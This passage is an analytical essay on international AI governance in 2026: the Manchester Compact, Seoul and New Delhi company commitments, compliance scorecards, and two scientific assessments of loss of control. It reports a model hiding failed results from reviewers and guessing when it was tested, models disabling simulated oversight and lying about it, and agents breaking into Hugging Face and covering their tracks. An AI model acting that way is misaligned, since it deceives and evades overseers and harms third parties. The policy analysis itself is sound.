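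*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that AI led 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them, and in 51 percent when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85 percent of runs, it suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the other tests harder to interpret.

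The figures on automated research show that AI does much more of the work than it did at the start of the year, but not that the process will continue without people or that oversight cannot improve alongside it. The test results support the case for outside checks more directly, because a model that conceals failures is an unreliable source of information about its own safety.

Burnham published the letter on 30 November and proposed a "Manchester Compact" to a committee of MPs the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

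- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, because developers disclose what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

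The third guardrail goes further than anything in the New Delhi declaration because it implies that outsiders will have access to a developer's internal work. The statement leaves open who the experts would be, whether they would see a model before its release, and what would happen if they found a problem. Most governments could accept the fourth guardrail without changing anything. Burnham has left most of the details to proposed international standards, which the AI Security Institute is to publish for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

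Those standards do not appear to have been published in the first days of December. The British government has also given two timetables. In a written answer on 27 November (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said full details of the G20 priorities would follow the Miami summit. Three days later, Burnham promised the standards before the summit. The two statements are compatible if the standards are only a draft for other governments to discuss, but members would then have very little time to study it before their leaders meet.

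The plan is modelled on the 2009 London G20 summit, which Gordon Brown hosted during the financial crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. The leaders in London created the Financial Stability Board, where officials agree on standards that each country then applies through its own law. This design is attractive for AI because it needs no treaty and leaves enforcement to home states. But Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. Banks had already failed, so the leaders faced a shared emergency, and the American government wanted coordinated action.

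Washington's position in 2026 was nearly the opposite. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the United States would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Stanciuc reported that President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called existential warnings a "HOAX". According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Trump rejects the global rules that Burnham wants. The same speech to the UN still included news of a British–American partnership on AI in defence, so the two governments do cooperate where they see a shared security interest.

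Britain has tried to avoid a confrontation. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats assured Trump officials, days before Burnham took office, that the new prime minister would not target American technology companies. The New Delhi declaration suggests that the Trump administration might sign a compact of voluntary standards with no new institution. Such a compact could still be useful if it settled how developers report incidents or what an evaluation should cover, but it would do little for independent checks if developers could refuse them.

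China's view is harder to establish. At the summits it joined the broad declarations but not the more detailed Seoul ministers' statement. It may also prefer the UN or its own organisation to a compact written in London. Enikos lists China's ambitions as an obstacle to the British plan, along with American reservations, warnings from technology companies and disagreements inside the British government. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, endorses British leadership on preventing loss of control but says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

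Burnham has relied on persuasion with the companies. The prime minister spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Burnham asked developers to be open and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, which lets them cooperate without committing them to anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had noted in July that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced capabilities. That uncertainty leaves the government with expertise to offer but little leverage over the companies.

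Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the international agreement before legislating at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. This order makes some sense, because a British law would reach few frontier developers directly, and a dispute over it could lose Britain American support at the G20. But Britain then enters the negotiation asking others to accept checks it has not imposed on Google DeepMind, the one leading laboratory on its own soil.

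The G20 process is also slow. The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. According to the institute's own evidence, AI's share of research at one leading developer rose from negligible to a quarter in six months, half the time the G20 process would take to reach a political commitment.

### Whether a few capable states should move first

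Supporters of small groups argue that only a handful of governments can regulate or test frontier developers, that these governments can agree faster on their own, and that others can join once the rules work. The Hiroshima code fits the argument about speed, as does cooperation between pairs of countries, whose institutes can start work without anyone else's consent. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

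A small group can still lack authority over the leading developers, however. The nine states behind the Paris declaration of November 2026 could name loss of control as a danger because no reluctant power took part, but this also meant that none of them had direct authority over OpenAI or Anthropic. If the United States stays out of the Manchester Compact, a British "coalition of the willing" would have much the same limitation. The United States and China, whose talks are separate from these efforts, form the smallest group with direct power over nearly all the leading developers.

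The opposing view is that rules made without most of the world lack legitimacy and reach. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe convention. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. Frontier AI will affect people in those 118 countries too. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Geneva meeting that AI was too consequential for a few to shape.

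Legitimacy aside, the value of universal membership depends on what a rule is meant to control. It currently adds little to a rule on how developers train and test frontier models, because most of the developers and computing power are in two countries. It adds much more to a rule on the misuse of open-weight models, because the police and regulators who would have to respond are in every country. Universal membership could also become more important for training rules if developers moved their data centres to states that were outside the agreement and saw no reason to enforce it.

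Wide membership is not always the cause of weak language, as the summit texts showed. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under one president and campaigned against new AI bodies under the next. That change of policy has probably limited these forums more than the number of participating governments has.

This favours a small group for rules on developers, provided it includes the developers' home states, and a wide group for access, misuse and the effects on countries that only use the technology. A small group could also publish its methods and let other governments help revise them, which the G7 did not do before it finished its code. The United States still has a veto at the G20, and it will chair any discussion of Britain's standards by the leaders in Miami.

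## Writing company commitments and checking whether they are kept

Governments negotiate with one another in these forums, but they want to change what companies do. They have passed a few laws, but have mostly asked companies for promises. The most important are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later.

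### The eight Seoul commitments

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. The full text in AGORA also sets out three outcomes for companies: managing the risks of their frontier models effectively (commitments I to V), being accountable for doing so (VI), and being suitably open with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

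| Commitment | What the company promises | Who defines the key term | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company decides when an earlier assessment is appropriate | Only the assessments that the company publishes |
| II | To set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable | The company, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government | Whether thresholds exist, and the company's reasons for them |
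| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | The company | The planned safeguards, but seldom how well they work |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, including not building or releasing it | The company | The stated process, but not whether the company followed it |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | The company, since the text sets no amount | Very little |
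| VI | To keep commitments I to V, and assign roles and "sufficient resources" to them | The company decides what is sufficient | The roles and committees that the company names |
| VII | To report publicly on implementation, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information | The company weighs the harm of disclosure against the benefit to society | Whether a report exists, but not what the company left out |
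| VIII | To explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its models and its framework | The company | Whether the explanation exists, even if the answer is that no one is involved |

In all eight cases the company judges its own compliance, and the text specifies no consequence for a breach. Home governments may receive details that the public does not, again "as appropriate", but they gain no power to act on them. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but did not name anyone to do it. The closest thing to a penalty in the text is the companies' promise to explain publicly any change in their approach.

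The commitments were loose partly because the signatories ranged from OpenAI to Samsung, and a rule precise enough for one would have made little sense for the other. The science of measuring dangerous capabilities was also immature in 2024, so a precise rule might have committed companies to the wrong test.

### The promise not to build or release a model

Commitment IV ends with the strongest sentence in the text. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Taken literally, this could require a company to abandon its most valuable product.

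For that to happen, the company must first set a threshold. It must then test the model, estimate how far its safeguards reduce the risk, and conclude that the remaining risk is too high and that no further safeguard would help. It makes each of these judgements itself, while competitors are preparing their own releases.

Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and tests show its new model can do this. The company adds a filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests and decides the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside biologist might disagree, because a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who made fifty attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The pledge provides no way to settle this disagreement, because it relies on the company's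 own assessment of the risk.

The company can also move the threshold, even a week before a release, as long as it gives its reasons in public. The promise not to "develop" a model is even weaker, because a company often cannot measure a dangerous ability until it has at least partly trained the model, and the text requires tests during training only where the company thinks them appropriate.

A threshold that a company sets for itself can still be useful. Employees who object to a release can cite it as a written standard, and journalists can compare it with the test results.

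### A version that an outsider could check

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that a pledge specify both its goal and the evidence that would show completion. Applied to the last sentence of commitment IV, that might produce the following:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the company will publish the thresholds in force when training began, the tests it ran and the results. If a result exceeds a threshold, the company will not release the model until a named outside evaluator has confirmed in writing that safeguards bring the risk below the threshold. The company will publish the confirmation no later than the day of release. A new threshold will apply only to models whose training begins at least 90 days after the company announces it.

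An outsider without special access could check most of this from dated documents. A company would be in breach if a confirmation were missing or if it changed a threshold after training began. Each company would still choose its own thresholds, because twenty very different signatories probably wouldn't accept anything stricter.

The new wording has drawbacks. A company that discovers its threshold was badly designed would have to keep using it for one more model. Some results would be dangerous to publish in full, so the evaluator might have to see a longer version than the public does. A company could also comply fully with a threshold set too high to matter, or with tests too weak to reveal what the model can do.

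### The New Delhi commitments

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

The first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use the companies' systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity (Fortune, 2026). The Indian IT ministry's stated aim was to help governments maximise the benefits of AI while mitigating the risks of technological change (quoted in Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The second commitment is to strengthen the testing of models in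 different languages and cultural settings. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) called this a clear but nonbinding requirement and credited it to years of research and advocacy.

These promises are easier to check than most of those from Seoul, because it is clear whether a company has published usage data and multilingual results. Comparing the results may be harder. Companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, so two companies could both comply by publishing figures that measure different things.

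The pledges are also easier to keep, since neither requires a company to delay or withhold a model. They meet a need in countries whose languages developers have neglected, but they do not replace the Seoul commitments on severe risk.

### Who published a safety framework

The simplest way to check the Seoul pledge is to count the frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, posted a list on 8 February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes documents from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had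 published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, covers two of the six latecomers, Mistral and Z.ai. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give European officials a framework.

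Twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, a compliance rate of 60 percent, but some of them would have done so anyway. Anthropic's first framework dates from September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three companies. If only those three would have published without the pledge, it added nine of a possible seventeen frameworks, which scores 0.53 on the scale Helm and Sprinz devised for environmental treaties. If four of the nine would also have published anyway, perhaps because European law was coming, the score falls to 0.38. Even the lower score is a real effect, and the rise from three to twelve in a few months is the best evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did.

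### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve documents element by element. All of them describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine contain capability thresholds, although commitment II requires every signatory to set some kind of threshold.

As of December 2025, nine companies' frameworks contained conditions for halting a release and eight contained conditions for halting development. Six contained both and so covered both halves of the Seoul promise: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting a release, Magic and Nvidia had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

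METR recorded whether each element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how firmly and fully each company had committed itself. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving less credit for "may consider" than for "will", and combined the scores into a weighted average.

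Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 percent. The documents were weakest on the points where a firm promise would matter most. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms outsiders could verify, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent. Most companies left the final decision to senior executives.

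These scores should be read with caution. The benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational, comes from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. But a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, by copying the best provision that any of the twelve companies had already adopted on each criterion. Much of the vagueness therefore comes from the companies' choices rather than the limits of the science.

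Because the study covers only documents, a company could score well by writing down promises it did not intend to keep, while a careful company with a brief framework would score badly.

### Scoring what companies do

The study of the White House commitments looked at evidence of what companies had done. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on topics including adversarial testing, security, labelling AI-generated content and public reporting. Fifteen companies had signed by September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

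The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledges. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 54 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero.

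A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report publicly. Some of the eleven companies also build few models and have few weights to protect. The high scores are ambiguous too, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without a pledge. The researchers suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing to show what they had changed, which would help to establish whether the pledge had made a difference.

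The G7 has come closest to a standing reporting system. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire for companies on how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. It published the first answers, from 19 organisations, that spring (OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*). The first round eventually produced 25 reports (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). A simpler second version followed in May 2026, with separate questions for developers and for organisations that only use AI. More than fifty organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, promised to complete it (OECD (2026)).

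By 19 November 2026 the OECD had listed 35 more reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had taken part, and at least three had reported twice. Amazon reported in 2025, but Meta and xAI had never reported, and Mistral's promised report had not appeared. No Chinese developer had reported. Organisations from India, Israel and South Korea had submitted reports, so location does not explain the absence of Chinese ones.

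Most participants are far from the frontier, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Their participation may help spread good habits, but it does nothing to check the leading developers. The OECD does not review or verify answers before publishing them, so outsiders get comparable material in one place but have to check it themselves.

### The 2026 scorecards

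Independent groups have taken on some of that work. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in up to six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they wished. Each company's overall grade is an average of these grades.

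The following table sets these grades beside each company's record on the voluntary schemes. The framework scores are those of Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Seoul safety framework | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice | Framework score | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | Signed | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | Signed | 33% | C |
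| Google DeepMind | Published | Yes | Signed | 20% | C |
| Meta | Published | No | Declined | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed but not published | No | No public position | None | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | No public position | None | D− |
| xAI | Published | No | Signed the safety and security chapter only | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | No public position | None | F |
| Mistral | Signed but not published | Promised | Signed | None | F |

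Whether a company signed a pledge is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral signed at Seoul and came last, below two Chinese companies that did not sign. The three companies that took part in everything have the best grades, but this does not show that taking part raised their grades. They may be the companies most willing to spend money on safety, or the most willing to write about it.

The index shares the main weakness of the earlier studies, since its compilers had to assume that companies' official reports were true. On the Seoul commitments, for instance, it records that Anthropic has substantially implemented its framework, but the evidence is Anthropic's own survey response. The panel is also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry's approach to advanced AI.

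Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. It also argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for parts of the index, but it does not explain why a company that promised to publish a framework has not done so.

Another approach is to test the models directly. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares what it would cost an attacker to defeat the safeguards of four leading models.

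### Alleged breaches and rewritten promises

Four developers agreed around the Bletchley summit to let the British institute test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so, the first prominent allegation that companies had not kept such a commitment. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology department replied that the new Seoul agreements, which were also voluntary, "speak for themselves" (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

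xAI provides a clearer case. Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. The draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the next month, no longer included those thresholds. In 2026 xAI failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time.

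That sequence shows how a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The August version of xAI's framework also replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. The second version defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and the third removed the number. The third version also allowed the company to justify a release by arguing that the model added little risk beyond that from competitors' models.

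Anthropic has revised its framework most openly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since 2023, five of them since February 2026. The first of those five removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic published a long explanation, as the Seoul text requires, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Even with an explanation, removing the promise leaves outsiders with less to enforce.

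According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both parts of the Seoul promise. The institute's index did not include the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Other parts of the frameworks improved over the same period, even as the promise that could cost companies the most became weaker. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta gave more detail on how it identifies threats, and Anthropic committed to outside audits.

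Company actions later in 2026 complicate this picture. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September. By 30 November Anthropic had gone further, delaying pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

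Anthropic therefore held back, nine months after it had deleted its promise to hold back even if other developers did not. The delay is evidence against the view that developers never give anything up for safety. It is weak evidence that pledges work, because the company's judgement in November probably mattered more than a commitment it had made in 2024 and later qualified.

### When promises become law

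The best argument for voluntary pledges is that legislators later made much of their content compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Each framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and a developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

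The EU's code of practice goes further than the Seoul text by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding and which the European Commission can enforce. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

It is uncertain how much of this legislators took from the Seoul pledge. The basic idea came from METR and Anthropic in 2023, and legislators could have taken it directly from them. But the pledge probably made their task easier. Once twelve companies had published frameworks, it was hard for the industry to argue that writing one was impractical, and legislators had working examples to draw on.

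Under both SB 53 and the European code, companies still choose their own thresholds, a weakness the pledges also had. California's fine may even encourage vague commitments, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to halt at a specific test result than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

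The recent revisions are consistent with that incentive, though they do not prove it. Five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. However, the Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The laws do more where they require a specific action by a deadline. In 2026, OpenAI said in a survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. California law now requires it to report one within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

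## Agreeing on the evidence: international scientific assessments

Even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body. If delegations enter a negotiation with different understandings of the technology, they argue about facts and interests at the same time, and a delegation that dislikes a rule can deny the risk behind it. Governments commission shared scientific assessments to settle as many factual disputes as possible before they negotiate.

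A scientific assessment usually involves no new experiments. It reviews existing research and describes what is known, what experts dispute and what no one has studied. Someone appoints the writers, outsiders comment on the drafts, and someone approves the final wording. The main model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In the two international assessments of AI, the experts decide the final wording.

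| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | A writing team of over 30, led by a chair | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | Experts from many countries |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Set the mandate | Help define the questions, review drafts and approve summaries |
| Final say on wording | The chair and writers | The members, by broad consensus | Governments for the summary, together with the experts |
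| Pace | About a year between editions, with shorter updates | A yearly report, with briefs in between | Six to seven years per cycle |

### The report that grew out of Bletchley

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. In between, the team issued two short updates, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), both available from Australia's Department of Industry. The chair and lead writers explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up.

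More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Specialists reviewed early drafts of each part, and then a combined draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of that panel, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). The writers decided which comments to accept.

China, India, Japan, France and the United Kingdom each nominated an adviser. The United States is not listed as having nominated one, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration. American science is still well represented, since many of the writers work at American universities and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The British government gave the most practical support, with staff from its AI Security Institute in the secretariat, and British and Indian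 ministers wrote forewords. A disclaimer states that nominating an adviser does not mean a government endorses the text.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI capabilities were still improving quickly but unevenly. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release had become less reliable because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them.

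This shared evidence had little visible influence on the summit that followed. In his foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called thresholds for dangerous capabilities a practical approach. Yet the New Delhi declaration left out thresholds and risk, perhaps partly because the report came out late, when the declaration was already being drafted.

### The UN's scientific panel

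The General Assembly established the UN Panel in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, fulfilling a promise in the Global Digital Compact. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). The members represent 37 nationalities, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

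The members first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the UN Global Dialogue opened. Ressa said at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half, according to the UN transcript. It covers seven domains, as listed on the web page for the *Preliminary Report*:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
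- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue's second session in May 2027.

Governments disagreed from the start about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to provide some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel's rules of procedure would be made.

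Both sides wanted to limit technology companies' involvement, yet four of the Panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding them would have deprived the Panel of people with inside knowledge of frontier systems. Their presence makes strict rules on conflicts of interest more important, but the founding resolution left those rules unsettled.

### Two accounts of losing control

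The two reports differ most clearly on the possibility that people lose control of AI. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They identify three conditions: a system can undermine control, it tends to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

The assessment then compared these conditions with the evidence. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and later made false statements about it. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The assessment concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind.

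The writers acknowledge that experts disagree. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers attribute this disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, behaviour and deployment. They do not put a probability on the risk, and say there is too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen so far would lead to it.

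The UN Panel's July report neither defines loss of control nor gives it a separate section, but its wording on the risk is firmer. The Panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, that current oversight cannot adequately manage it, and that reliable methods of keeping control are lacking. It does not mention experts who find the severe scenarios implausible. It lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including labour markets and the malicious use of biology, but loss of control is not among them.

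The firmer tone partly reflects a more modest claim, because someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still agree that no one has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. But the Panel's July report handles disagreement with a general disclaimer that the report is a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described the report more strongly, as "the minimum we all agree on". A government reading it cannot tell whether anyone dissented on loss of control, or why. The International AI Safety Report is more useful to negotiators here because it shows what kind of evidence might change a sceptic's mind.

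An incident that summer tested both accounts. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that the agents started from a seemingly harmless task but set themselves dangerous sub-goals, organised themselves into hierarchies and tried to cover their tracks. On 21 September the Panel published a brief on the case, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

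The Panel's brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is much broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report, because it can include a lapse that people later correct. The Hugging Face incident could qualify under the Panel's definition but falls outside the narrower one, since people stopped the agents. Two governments using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

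Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the three conditions from the February report, which described only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities, seen mostly in laboratories. That part of the assessment was out of date within months. The incident does not show that the severe scenarios are likely. The Panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that systems will stay controllable. They also acknowledged the more ordinary lesson that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

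Agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The Panel's July report also cites the 2026 report repeatedly. Bengio also campaigns for action in a personal capacity. Two days after the brief appeared, he told the UN Security Council that it "faces an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A government that wants to dismiss the assessments can point to that speech, although dozens of other experts with varied views also worked on them.

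### What government approval would add

The IPCC's procedure requires governments to approve sentences about the climate, which makes it awkward for them to dispute those sentences in the next negotiation. But any government can ignore either AI report without contradicting itself.

But approval takes time and lets governments weaken the text. IPCC cycles last six to seven years, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UN's biodiversity panel also has governments approve its summaries and takes about three years. At the launch of the July report, Bengio cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as a reason to keep science and policy apart.

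Even three years is a long time in AI. The UN Panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer in a year. Even the slower rate would make them more than a thousand times longer over a six-year cycle. The trend may not last that long, but a report approved at the end of such a cycle would probably describe systems no longer in use.

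The Panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make good decisions, but if they wait for conclusive proof they may miss the chance to prevent harm. By this standard, the full IPCC procedure is too slow for frontier AI. The Panel took only four months from its first meeting to its first report, and about two months from the Hugging Face incident to its brief.

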